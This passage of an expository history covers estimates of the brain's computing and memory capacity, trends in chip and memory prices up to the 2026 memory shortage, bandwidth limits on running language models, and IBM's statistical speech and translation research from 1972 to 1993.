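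The best evidence for a very high figure concerned single neurons. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) needed a seven-layer neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Their network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so 100 billion copies would use 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. They thought a smaller network could probably make the same predictions, and Carlsmith treated their result as suggestive.

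Estimates much above 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s are unlikely to be right. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform only about that many ordinary FLOP/s. This isn't a strict limit, because the brain may not work by ordinary FLOPs.

Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower figure more convincing. Neurons are noisy, and many seem to carry the same information, which a reliable computer could store just once. He also tried the method of counting parts on a V100 chip, which has 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks a billion times per second. A researcher who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10^19 operations per second. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Nobody knows whether counting synapses leads to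 the same kind of error.

Estimates based on communication speed are no more conclusive. Paul Christiano thought the brain moves information no better than a V100 GPU, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers and estimated 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either calculation.

More recent work has not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s, with a band from 10^15 to 10^17, but explicitly as a unit for comparing civilizations' computing power, not as the amount needed to reproduce a mind. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found that simulations with simplified neurons had approached the size of a human brain on large GPU clusters. They concluded that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than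 processing speed does. They also considered it unresolved which biological details an emulation needs, so the choice among Sandberg and Bostrom's levels remains open.

### A brain's worth of computing for $1,000

Moravec's price forecast is easier to check than his brain estimate. He expected home computers costing about $1,000 to reach 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, before 2030. Epoch AI's average for AI chips sold in late 2025 is 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. Dividing by 16 bits per operation gives 8.75 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar, or about 9 × 10^13 per second for $1,000. At the recent growth rate of 49 percent a year, this would have reached Moravec's figure in about four months.

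That figure is a peak rating and covers the chip alone. Inflation makes Moravec's prediction easier to meet, since $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,000 in 2025. If the growth rate holds, a machine costing $1,000 in 1998 money would deliver 10^14 operations a second sometime between the end of 2027 and early 2029, just within his deadline. This assumes that the rest of the computer costs as much as the chip and that the program achieves the usual 30 to 50 percent of the chip's peak.

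The result depends on counting 16-bit matrix operations as instructions, whereas Moravec based his target on what a general-purpose computer can do. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an H100 provides about 2.6 × 10^12 operations per second per $1,000, which is a fortieth of the target, or a twentieth after adjusting for inflation. His forecast therefore looks right for neural networks, but hardware looks far behind it for most other programs.

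Moravec's forecast was also more cautious than his stated growth rate required. A thousand dollars bought 1 MIPS in 1990, and at one doubling a year it would have bought 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the brain, by about 2017. He forecast that this would happen in the 2020s, so when progress slowed, the forecast could still come true as late as 2029, more than a decade after 2017.

Even a perfect price forecast would say nothing about the brain, because chip prices follow the same trend whatever the brain's power is. At the late-2025 average, the chips for each estimate would have cost:

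| Estimate | Operations per second | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 10^12 | $11 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10^13 | $110 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,100 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | $11,000 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | $230,000 |
| Bostrom, upper bound | 10^17 | $1.1 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing neurons | 10^18 | $11 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical activity | 10^22 | $110 billion |

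Testing Moravec's estimate requires a program that can do what a person does. If one succeeded, it would show that the computing power it used was enough, but not that all of it was needed. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares this with counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then that many are enough to span the river, but a more skilled builder might use fewer. If no program succeeded, the estimate might be too low, or programmers might not have found the right software.

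Judging by modern language models, 10^14 operations a second seems like a lot of computing for running a program. Moravec's 1976 figure of 10^12 would already be enough to run a large model at about the pace of speech, given enough memory. Training a large model takes far more computing. Moravec's factory computer, a thousand times as powerful as the robot's, would perform 10^17 operations a second and need more than thirty years to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

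## How much memory and storage a thinking machine needs

A machine as fast as the brain would also need enough memory to store what it knew. Moravec estimated how much by counting synapses, where most of the brain's memory seems to be. Each synapse can be in one of a number of distinguishable states, and he allowed one byte per synapse, enough for 256 states. With 100 trillion synapses, the brain would hold 100 trillion bytes, or 100 million megabytes.

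Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, had already arrived at a figure nearly a million times smaller. His 1986 paper *How Much Do People Remember?* based its estimate on how well people did on memory tests rather than on synapses.

### Counting synapses or testing people

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory* (Merkle, 1988) explains Landauer's method. Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured how much information came out. He analyzed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took a test, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would raise the score. Many experiments also tested people who had never seen or heard the material, to measure how well people could score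 by guessing.

Information theory converts such scores into bits. On a true-or-false question, a person who guesses is right half the time and has no information about the answer. A person who is right three times out of four has 0.19 bits, and one who is always right has one bit. Landauer divided the amount of information people retained by the time they spent studying, and got about two bits per second for every kind of material.

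Seventy years of 16-hour days come to about 1.5 billion seconds, so a person who learned at that rate all day would store 3 billion bits. Merkle gives the lifetime total as somewhat over a billion, probably accurate to within a factor of ten. A round billion bits is 125 megabytes, and the gap is:

100 trillion bytes × 8 bits = 8 × 10^14 bits

8 × 10^14 / 10^9 = 800,000

Moravec and Landauer could both be right, because Moravec estimated the capacity of the storage material and Landauer estimated how much learned information people can demonstrate. If both figures are correct, the brain uses 100,000 synapses for every bit that a person could show in a test. Synapses also do the brain's computing, and many probably store the same information. Merkle distrusted synapse counts because a large number of synapses doesn't prove that all of them add to memory.

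Landauer's figure leaves a lot out. Merkle notes that it excludes working memory and skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer's correction for guessing also removes the knowledge that makes people good at guessing. They learned this knowledge too, perhaps at the same two bits a second, but nobody had measured how fast a baby learns to see. The figure also omits the information people inherit. Moravec put the human genome at a few billion bits, which is more than Landauer's total for a lifetime of learning, although only part of the genome concerns the brain.

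Merkle concluded that a machine with human abilities might need "little more hardware than we now have", if people knew how to organize it. This is close to McCarthy's position, but Merkle treats an estimate of memory as an estimate for the whole machine. According to Moravec, robot programs had grown to tens of millions of bytes by 1998, most of it learned from examples. Their size was within about a factor of ten of Landauer's figure, but they contained far less knowledge than a person has.

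### What each estimate would have cost

Most histories of memory prices rely on figures that John McCallum, a retired computer science professor, collected for the years from 1957 onward. Our World in Data's *Historical price of memory* (2024) adjusts them for inflation up to 2023, and Stanford's *Memory Prices* continues them to 2026. The Stanford series uses the lowest listed retail price, so most buyers paid more.

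Working memory today is mostly DRAM, a chip that stores each bit as an electric charge. In McCallum's data, used in AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, the price per gigabyte falls by 36 percent a year after inflation, or tenfold about every five years. In 1976, Moravec gave the same rate for electronics.

The table shows roughly what the parts for each estimate would have cost, in dollars of the day.

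| Medium and year | Price per gigabyte | Landauer, 125 megabytes | Moravec, 100 million megabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, 1976 | $70 million | $9 million | $7 trillion |
| Working memory, 1987 | $2 million | $250,000 | $200 billion |
| Working memory, 1997 | $15,000 | $1,900 | $1.5 billion |
| Working memory, 2005 | $76 | $10 | $7.6 million |
| Working memory, 2009 | $14.50 | $1.80 | $1.5 million |
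| Working memory, September 2025 | $2.69 | $0.34 | $270,000 |
| Working memory, August 2026 | $11.84 | $1.50 | $1.2 million |
| Disk, 1976 | $600,000 | $75,000 | $60 billion |
| Disk, 1981 | $300,000 | $38,000 | $30 billion |
| Disk, 1990 | $10,000 | $1,300 | $1 billion |
| Disk, 1997 | $100 | $13 | $10 million |
| Disk, 2004 | $1 | $0.13 | $100,000 |
| Disk, 2010 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $10,000 |

The memory prices for 1987 and 1997 are for server memory and come from Gray and Graefe's *The Five-Minute Rule Ten Years Later* (1997). Gray and Graefe call the drop 200-fold, but their figures, $2,000 and $15 a megabyte, give about 130-fold. The prices for 2005, 2009 and 2025 are what one buyer paid, as recorded in Battlepenguin's *When was the last time RAM was this expensive* (2026). The disk prices from 1981 on come from a list by Ivan Smith in The Mary Sue's *The Cost of a Gigabyte Over the Years*.

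Both 1976 figures are estimates and could be off by a factor of two or three. The memory figure is worked back from 1997 at AI Impacts' average rate. The disk figure assumes that the price fell steadily from $10,000 a megabyte for the first disk drive, which IBM introduced in 1956, to Smith's 1981 price. History of Information's *IBM 305 RAMAC at U.S. Army Red River Arsenal* gives the $10,000 figure.

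If Landauer was right, storage was hardly an obstacle even in 1976. The 125 megabytes he estimated would have filled about 300 PDP-10 tape reels, or a set of disks costing half as much as the processor. Holding it in working memory would have taken about a hundred fully equipped PDP-10s, but by 1997 a hobbyist could have bought that much memory. The amount Moravec estimated would have cost more in 1976 than the American economy produced in a year, and that much working memory still cost more than a million dollars in 2009.

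Moravec's original budget allowed too little for memory. At the 1976 price of $70,000 a megabyte, the $500 he allowed for extra memory in each small computer would have bought about 7 kilobytes. The full memory of a PDP-10 would have cost roughly a hundred times his allowance. This probably explains much of the error in his starting price.

His 1998 forecast has a similar weakness. By his own estimate, the $1,000 machine he expected before 2030 would also need 100 million megabytes of memory. If prices had kept falling at the old rate, that much memory would have become cheap enough around 2028 or 2029. But after 2010 McCallum's prices fell by only 15 percent a year. In September 2025 the memory would have cost $270,000, about 135 times his budget, which inflation had raised from $1,000 to $2,000. At 15 percent a year, prices would take another 30 years to fall that far, and AI chips should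 reach his target for speed long before then.

*The Kernel's Write* (2026) attributes the slowdown in DRAM's price decline to the capacitors, the parts of the chip that hold the charge, because manufacturers struggle to make them any smaller. Its claim that the cost per bit has leveled off for over a decade is a little too strong, since one Battlepenguin buyer paid $5.94 a gigabyte in 2016 and $1.41 for the same type of memory in early 2025.

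### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Prices then rose sharply. One 32-gigabyte memory kit sold for $90 in July 2025 and $459 about a year later (Tom's Hardware, *One year into the AI-induced RAM apocalypse*, 2026). The cheapest comparable kit cost $379. By mid-February 2026, German retail prices for memory had more than quadrupled in five months, and hard disks cost 51 percent more (Tom's Hardware, 2026). In June, Apple raised the price of an unchanged MacBook Pro from $1,699 to $1,999 (Oreskovic, *Even Apple supply chain maestro Tim Cook couldn’t dodge the memory chip*, 2026).

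AI data centers caused most of this. Their chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor. HBM competes with ordinary memory for factory capacity, and data centers also buy a lot of ordinary memory for their servers. Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, announced in December 2025 that it would close its consumer brand, Crucial, to focus on larger customers.

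In TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the research firm Counterpoint estimates that DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 369 percent more than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4 percent, so average revenue per unit of memory rose about 4.5-fold. Such a large increase with so little extra output indicates a shortage, because the cost of making a chip cannot have risen nearly as much.

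Memory now takes up a large share of spending on AI. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and the flash chips used for long-term storage account for 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, and forecasts 68 percent for 2027. Part of that increase would come from higher prices, so the companies' memory capacity would grow more slowly than their spending on it.

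Memory prices show no sign of returning to their old levels soon. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise another 10 to 15 percent in the last quarter of 2026. Its quarterly forecasts for 2027, listed in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), compound to a further rise of 8 to 31 percent over the year. New factories should eventually end the shortage, but they will not by themselves solve the capacitor problem.

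### One megabyte per MIPS

Moravec's rule was that a computer should have one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's memory law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, and *Petascale Computational Systems* lists it among the rules of thumb that had held for forty years. Dividing a computer's memory by its speed gives roughly the time it takes to run through everything in memory once. If each instruction handles one byte, a computer that follows the rule takes one second.

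The earliest electronic computers had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations a second. Medium-sized computers of 1980 had a million bytes and did a million calculations a second. Both figures reached a billion in the supercomputers of 1990 and up to a trillion in the best machines of 1998. The PDP-10 also fits this pattern of roughly equal numbers fairly well. It had 1.2 megabytes of memory and a speed between 0.38 and 1 MIPS, so it took one to three seconds to go through its memory at one byte per instruction.

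Moravec explained the rule with Apple's Macintosh, which ran at half a MIPS for years while its memory grew.

| Model | Memory in megabytes | Seconds to run through memory | Moravec's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Macintosh, 1984 | 1/8 | 0.25 | Very fast, but limited to small programs |
| "Fat Mac" | 1/2 | 1 | Ran larger programs at tolerable speed |
| Mac Plus | 1 | 2 | Verging on slow |
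| Mac Classic | 4 | 8 | Intolerably slow |

He thought customers keep the ratio of speed to memory steady by asking whether their next dollar would do more good spent on speed or on memory. The rule suits machines that deal with people, but audio and video processors have many MIPS per megabyte, and automatic data libraries have many megabytes per MIPS.

Moravec was pleased to find that the brain also fits the ratio of one megabyte per MIPS, with 100 million of each. This is weak support for either number, because he chose one byte per synapse as a convenient guess, and the speed depends on how he scaled up from the retina. Using Sarpeshkar's measurements of the retina would give the brain about 25 megabytes per MIPS. Combining Landauer's estimate of memory with Moravec's estimate of speed would give it about a millionth of a megabyte per MIPS.

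An AI chip is nowhere near the rule. NVIDIA's GB300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM and a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Counting each operation as an instruction:

288 × 10^9 bytes / (2.5 × 10^15 operations per second) = 0.000115 seconds

The chip has about a ten-thousandth of a megabyte of memory per MIPS, 8,700 times less than the rule requires. It would need 2.5 million gigabytes to follow the rule. That much memory would cost about $30 million at August 2026 retail prices, while the chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Neural networks can work with much less memory because a chip can fetch a parameter once and use it in hundreds of calculations. In that respect, an AI chip is more like Moravec's video processors than his personal computers.

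### Reading the whole model for every token

The GB300's arithmetic circuits can use data faster than it reaches them, and the calculation for the chip leaves out this delay. The chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read its memory, is about 8 trillion bytes a second. Reading all 288 gigabytes therefore takes about 36 milliseconds, some 300 times as long as the arithmetic alone.

The speed at which a chip can read from memory limits how fast a language model can write. The model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory, because the small, fast memory next to its arithmetic circuits can hold only a tiny part of a large model.

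Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, has 70 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. At two bytes each, they occupy 140 gigabytes. For one user on one GB300, the two limits are:

Memory: 8 × 10^12 bytes per second / 1.4 × 10^11 bytes per token = 57 tokens per second

Arithmetic: 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s / 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token = 18,000 tokens per second

The memory limit is about 300 times lower than the arithmetic limit, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time. A chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory would not write any faster.

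Companies get around this by serving many users at once. After reading a parameter, the chip can apply it to the next token of every conversation before reading another. With about 300 conversations, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the parameters. Training and processing a user's prompt are also efficient, because all the tokens are known in advance and the chip can process many of them together.

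Conversations also take up memory, which is one reason AI companies want so much of it. To avoid repeating earlier work, the model keeps intermediate results for every previous token. For Llama 3.1 70B, these take up about a third of a megabyte per token. A GB300 has 148 gigabytes left after loading the parameters, enough for about 450,000 tokens. If 300 users share that space, each gets only about 1,500 tokens, or a few pages of text. Four users with 100,000 tokens each would nearly fill it. The chip must also read these results for each new token, so long conversations use up bandwidth as well as space.

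Designers can reduce memory traffic by activating only some of a model's parameters for each token, although all of them still have to be stored. Using fewer bits per number reduces both traffic and storage. Some chips avoid HBM altogether. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Groq chip that reads on-chip memory at roughly 80 trillion bytes a second, ten times the GB300's rate. That memory holds only hundreds of megabytes, so Llama 3.1 70B would have to be spread over hundreds of chips.

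Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth for decades. Gholami and colleagues' *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) found that over 20 years the peak speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold, while DRAM bandwidth rose 100-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips rose 30-fold. These are yearly gains of about 73, 26 and 19 percent. To keep the hardware busy, a program therefore has to do 600 times as much arithmetic on each byte it reads from memory as it did at the start of that period.

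Memory has also lagged behind performance in NVIDIA's chips. From the P100 to the GB300, performance grew 200-fold, while memory capacity grew 18-fold, from 16 to 288 gigabytes, and bandwidth grew 11-fold. The gap may be widening more slowly now. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* finds that 16-bit speed grew sevenfold and bandwidth fourfold from the A100 of 2020 to the B200 of 2024.

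Forecasts based only on operations per second leave out this limit. The limit matters more for running a model than for training one, and most for a machine that has to respond quickly to a single person, as Moravec's robots would.

### Parameters and synapses

The leading American laboratories don't publish the sizes of their models, but some Chinese developers do. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The table compares the storage it needs, at one byte per parameter, with Llama's and with the two estimates for humans.

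| | Bits | Multiple of Landauer's figure | Share of Moravec's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 10^9 | 1 | 1/800,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, two bytes per parameter | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1,100 | 1/700 |
| Kimi K2, one byte per parameter | 8 × 10^12 | 8,000 | 1/100 |
| Moravec | 8 × 10^14 | 800,000 | 1 |

Parameters and synapses do different amounts of work, so comparing their numbers, as people often do, is unsound, even though both set how strongly one unit influences another. Kimi K2 has a hundredth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, but one parameter may replace many synapses. A language model applies the same parameters at every position in a text, whereas the brain needs separate synapses to detect edges in each part of the visual field. A parameter can also be used far more often. On Carlsmith's figures, a synapse carries at most about one signal a second, while a GB300 serving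 300 short conversations could use each of Llama's parameters thousands of times a second.

A synapse may do things that a parameter cannot. It changes with use, over periods from milliseconds to years, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Nobody knows how many parameters one synapse is equivalent to.

Parameter counts are also hard to compare with Landauer's figure, because he measured what people had retained and a parameter count measures storage space. A proper comparison would test a model as he tested people. Still, a rough calculation suggests why models need so much more storage than his figure. A person hearing 10 trillion tokens, about what a large model reads in training, at five tokens a second would need 63,000 years. At Landauer's two bits a second, that person would retain 4 × 10^12 bits, about half of Kimi K2's storage. The agreement is partly luck,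 since much of the text repeats itself and nobody has shown that the two-bit rate applies to models. But a model could retain thousands of times Landauer's figure simply because it has read far more than anyone could in a lifetime.

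## IBM's search for machine-readable text, 1972 to 1993

Developers can now train a language model on trillions of words. In the 1970s, IBM researchers who wanted to learn the patterns of English from examples struggled to find even a million suitable words in machine-readable form.

IBM's speech recognition group did not lack computers. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist who took over the group in 1972, explained its origins in a 2009 lecture, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*. He said IBM had worried that computers would soon be so powerful that nobody would need better ones. Somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing, and a task force formed in 1971 recommended setting up a group to work on it.

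### Choosing the most probable sentence

Most of IBM's rivals wrote rules by hand to turn sounds into words. Jelinek's group instead asked which string of words, W, was most probable given the recorded sound, A. By Bayes' rule, that probability equals P(A given W) × P(W) / P(A). The sound is the same for every candidate sentence, so the program can ignore P(A) and look for:

best W = the W with the highest P(A given W) × P(W)

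The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that someone saying W would produce that sound. The second, the language model, is the probability that anyone would say W. Church and Mercer, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora* (1993), illustrate why both matter. "Writer" and "rider" sound almost the same in many American accents, so the acoustic model can't separate them. A good language model can use the surrounding words to choose between them, because people talk about writers of novels and riders of horses.

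The acoustic model needed little data. An older IBM system with hand-tuned scores had recognized 35 percent of its test sentences. Two members of the group spent several weeks preparing starting values for the new system by hand. With those values it got two of ten sentences right, and the search was too slow for them to test more. After training on 200 recorded sentences, it got 77 of 100 right, and after training on 1,070 it got 83.

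These tests used an artificial grammar, which generated sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." The grammar specified the exact probability of every sentence, whereas for real English the group had to estimate the probabilities from text.

### 125 billion trigrams

Around 1978, Jelinek's group set out to recognize sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A linguist on the staff had promised to "just make a little grammar" for natural English but never did. The computer designer John Cocke suggested using trigrams, or sequences of three words, and the group did. In a trigram model, the probability of each word depends only on the two words before it. To estimate how often "to" follows "we need", for example, the program divides the number of times "we need to" occurs by the number of times "we need" occurs.

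A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion possible trigrams (5,000 × 5,000 × 5,000). The standard collection of English text at the time was the Brown Corpus, which researchers at Brown University had assembled by taking about 2,000 words from each of 500 documents printed in 1961. It has 1,014,312 words, so it can contain at most about one in 125,000 of the possible trigrams.

That fraction exaggerates the shortage, because most of the 125 billion are nonsense. But even a far larger corpus misses many sensible ones. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) reports 75 million different trigrams in IBM's training text, 54 million of which occurred only once. With so many trigrams that rare, any new document was bound to contain some that were missing from the training text.

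An unseen trigram has a count of zero, which makes the probability of the whole sentence zero, so the recognizer is certain to get that sentence wrong. Jelinek's group avoided this by smoothing, which combines the trigram estimate with estimates from shorter sequences:

P(third word) = a × trigram frequency + b × pair frequency + c × single-word frequency

The weights a, b and c add up to one. Suppose the training text never contains "the faulty printer", but "printer" follows "faulty" once in 50 times and makes up one word in 2,000 overall. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.0005, or about 0.006, so the sentence is now possible, though not very likely. To choose the weights, the group held back part of the text and found the values that predicted it best. The trigram got more weight when its first two words were common, because its frequency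 was then more reliable.

Smoothing let the group build a useful model with far fewer than 125 billion words. Jelinek had promised IBM's management a system that worked in essentially real time by 1984, and the group delivered it. The system, Tangora, had to be trained separately for each speaker, and speakers had to pause between words.

### Text typed for other purposes

Robert Mercer, who joined the group in 1972, described the hunt for text in a 2013 talk with his colleague Peter Brown. At first the group wanted a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, which ruled out most of what they found. According to Brown and Mercer (2013), in *Oh, yes, everything's right on schedule, Fred*, they tried:

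- IBM's own manuals, which used too many different words and hardly read like English;
- Voice of America broadcasts in Basic English, which supposedly had 850 words but did not count names or the different forms of verbs;
- children's books such as the Hardy Boys series, of which typists entered about a million words before the group gave up on them for the same reason;
- patents on lasers, which the US patent office had already put on computers.

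The patents yielded sentences totaling 1.5 million words, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Jelinek's lecture leaves out this stage and goes straight from the artificial grammar to office correspondence.

The group's collection grew with its ambitions. Brown's former employer supplied news stories from the Associated Press. The American Printing House for the Blind had novels and magazines on computer because it printed them in Braille. An oil company would not release whole documents, but it agreed to provide a sorted list of every 11-word sequence in them. Nearly all the sequences were unique, so the group could reconstruct the original text, a process it described to the company as compressing the data.

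IBM's largest in-house source of machine-readable text was the depositions from a lawsuit. The US government sued the company for monopoly in 1969 and dropped the case 13 years later. While the case was open, IBM hired hundreds of keypunch operators to enter the depositions. Cocke tested whether a collection covered English broadly by looking for words such as "hacksaw" and "pickle", and only the depositions passed.

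Mercer was speaking from memory, but his figures can be compared with the list of sources in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992). Brown and colleagues trained a trigram model on 583 million words from 18 sources.

| Source | Millions of words, 1992 list | Mercer's recollection |
|---|---|---|
| United Press International | 203.8 | Not mentioned |
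| IBM depositions | 93.2 | About 100 |
| Canadian Parliament, English text | 85.0 | No figure |
| Amoco office correspondence | 54.9 | No figure (probably the oil company) |
| Washington Post | 40.9 | Not mentioned |
| American Printing House for the Blind | 30.2 | 60 |
| IBM office correspondence, three sites | 25.5 | "A couple of million" from one physicist |
| Associated Press | 24.1 | 20 |
| Time magazines, reference books and others | 22.3 | Not mentioned |

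The rows add up to 580 million words, three million short of the printed total. Mercer remembered most sizes well but doubled the figure for the Printing House. The discrepancy is bigger for IBM's office correspondence, which Church and Mercer put at 90 million words. The 1992 model may have used only part of it.

IBM could have paid for this much typing. At 50 words a minute, six hours a day and 250 days a year, one typist enters 4.5 million words annually, so 583 million words would take about 130 typist-years. That was far more than a small research group could afford, but the company's lawyers had commissioned work on a similar scale. Storage was also affordable by 1990. At about six characters a word, the collection came to some 3.4 gigabytes, and disks to hold it would have cost about $1 million in 1981 but only $34,000 in 1990. The text was scarce mainly because nobody had a strong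 enough reason to type it just for research.

The 1992 model predicted English much better than earlier programs but worse than people. It needed 1.75 bits to encode each character of the Brown Corpus, compared with 4.43 for a standard file-compression program. Shannon had estimated about 1.25 for human readers, although he used a smaller alphabet. Brown and colleagues admitted that the trigram idea "seems almost moronic" as linguistics, since it ignores meaning and grammar. More text would have improved the counts, but a trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it, however much text it is trained on.

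### Translation from the parliamentary record

The Canadian Parliament publishes its debates, known as Hansard, in English and French. In the 1980s, Cocke sat next to someone on a plane who told him that both versions were available in computer-readable form. The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, reports that a tape arrived at IBM soon afterwards and that there is no official record of who approved it. In its own papers, the group says only that the text came from the Canadian government.

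Accounts differ on whether the idea of translation or the text came first. Jelinek recalled that he and Mercer thought of translation on their after-lunch walks and then searched for a suitable pair of languages. Brown remembered Cocke pressing the group to use the French text, which it finally did while Jelinek was on his summer vacation. Asked at the 2013 talk why they had chosen translation, Mercer answered, "Probably because of the Hansards data." Both versions may be partly true, but Brown's better explains why the group had already been using the English half for speech recognition. The work probably began in the summer of 1987, since *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988) described it as less than a year old.

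The group reused its speech recognition formula. To translate a French sentence F, the program looked for the English sentence E with the highest P(F given E) × P(E). The language model, P(E), needed only English text. The translation model, P(F given E), needed sentences paired with their translations, but the Hansard translators had not always worked sentence by sentence.

In *Aligning Sentences in Parallel Corpora*, Brown, Lai and Mercer (1991) matched English sentences with their French translations by comparing the number of words in each, ignoring what the words meant. Long English sentences usually have long French translations. Their program also used speakers' names and times in the record as fixed points. The text, from 1973 to 1986, had 85.0 million English words and 97.9 million French ones, counting punctuation. In ten days on a mainframe, the program produced nearly three million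 pairs, and a check of 1,000 pairs found six mistakes.

The program then had to learn which words matched within each pair. It started by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. If one pair is "house" and "maison", and another is "blue house" and "maison bleue", the first pair raises the probability that "house" means "maison". In the second pair, "house" therefore probably accounts for "maison", which leaves "bleue" for "blue". The program repeated this over all the pairs, using each round's probabilities to improve the next. It also learned how many French words each English word tends to produce and how far words move within a sentence. It learned to translate "hear" almost always as "bravo", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" when French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!"

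The first translation results were modest. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, limited the English vocabulary to 1,000 words and tested the program on 73 sentences. It translated 48 percent of them reasonably, but only 5 percent exactly as the official translators had. Correcting the output took about 60 percent fewer keystrokes than typing the official translations from scratch.

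Warren Weaver proposed statistical translation in 1949. The 1990 paper attributed its long neglect to weak computers and a shortage of computer-readable text. By 1990, computing power was again a tighter limit than data. The group had obtained about 100 million words of Hansard in each language, but it used only about 1 percent of its data for the translation model and 10 percent for the language model. Brown recalled that translating a ten-word sentence took ten minutes on a workstation. By 1994 the group had trained its system, Candide, on 2.2 million sentence pairs, which took the equivalent of ten days on 15 workstations. On parliamentary sentences of 15 words or fewer, the system's accuracy rose from 45 percent in 1992 to 62 percent in 1993.

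Many specialists disliked the approach. A reviewer of the 1988 paper wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science". Jelinek remembered this as a rejection, but Brown said the conference accepted the paper, and it did appear in the proceedings.

Canada already owned the text and had funded translation research since 1965. According to The Walrus, a team in Saskatchewan used the frequency of word patterns, but the government stopped funding it in the 1970s and backed a Montreal team that wrote detailed grammars and dictionaries. The Montreal project closed in 1981, and its only working system translated weather bulletins.

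### Text for everyone else

Most researchers could not copy IBM because they had neither its computers nor its text. Church and Mercer noticed that, in a standard collection of speech recognition papers, most of the contributors who relied on hand-written knowledge worked at universities, and most of those who relied on data worked in industry. They suggested that some of the university researchers had chosen hand-written knowledge because they could not afford the data-based approach.

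In February 1989 the Association for Computational Linguistics set up a Data Collection Initiative to gather text and distribute it at cost. *Text on Tap*, by its chairman, Mark Liberman of Bell Laboratories, describes the first eight months. The volunteers had no funding but had obtained several hundred million words, including 100 million of English Hansard from IBM and another 200 million of bilingual Hansard directly from Canada. They planned to begin with a sample of 30 million words, the most that would fit on one 12-inch reel of tape after compression. Uncompressed, the sample would have filled about 400 of the small reels used with the PDP-10.

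Much of the work was getting permission and making sense of the tapes. Publishers stored text with undocumented typesetting codes, and Liberman needed a page of instructions to extract *Tom Sawyer* and other classics from one format. Some important text came through personal favors. In Language Log's *Thanks, Bill Dunn!*, Liberman recalls persuading a Dow Jones executive to give him three years of *Wall Street Journal* text. When he asked for more in about 1992, the executive's successors were horrified that the company had released the earlier text on an informal agreement, but they agreed to provide more, probably for a fee.

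Jelinek had meanwhile asked the American military's research agency, DARPA, to support a permanent collection. He thought IBM should not run it, because owners of text would demand too much money from such a rich company. The result was the Linguistic Data Consortium, which opened at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992.

By 1993, according to Church and Mercer, many places had hundreds of millions or even billions of words of text. Ten years earlier, researchers had considered the million-word Brown Corpus large. Church and Mercer illustrated the benefit of more text with the word "imaginable", which never occurs in the Brown Corpus but occurs 36 times in 46 million words of Associated Press news from 1988. They acknowledged a dispute over whether a corpus should be balanced, with a planned mixture of topics and styles, or just as large as possible. American industrial laboratories generally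 preferred size.

### Cyc and knowledge entered by hand

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a different attempt to give computers the knowledge they lacked, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Its staff used a logical language to write down common-sense facts and rules, such as that people stay dead once they die. Lenat argued that ordinary text leaves out most of this knowledge because writers assume their readers already have it. He expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading once it knew enough.

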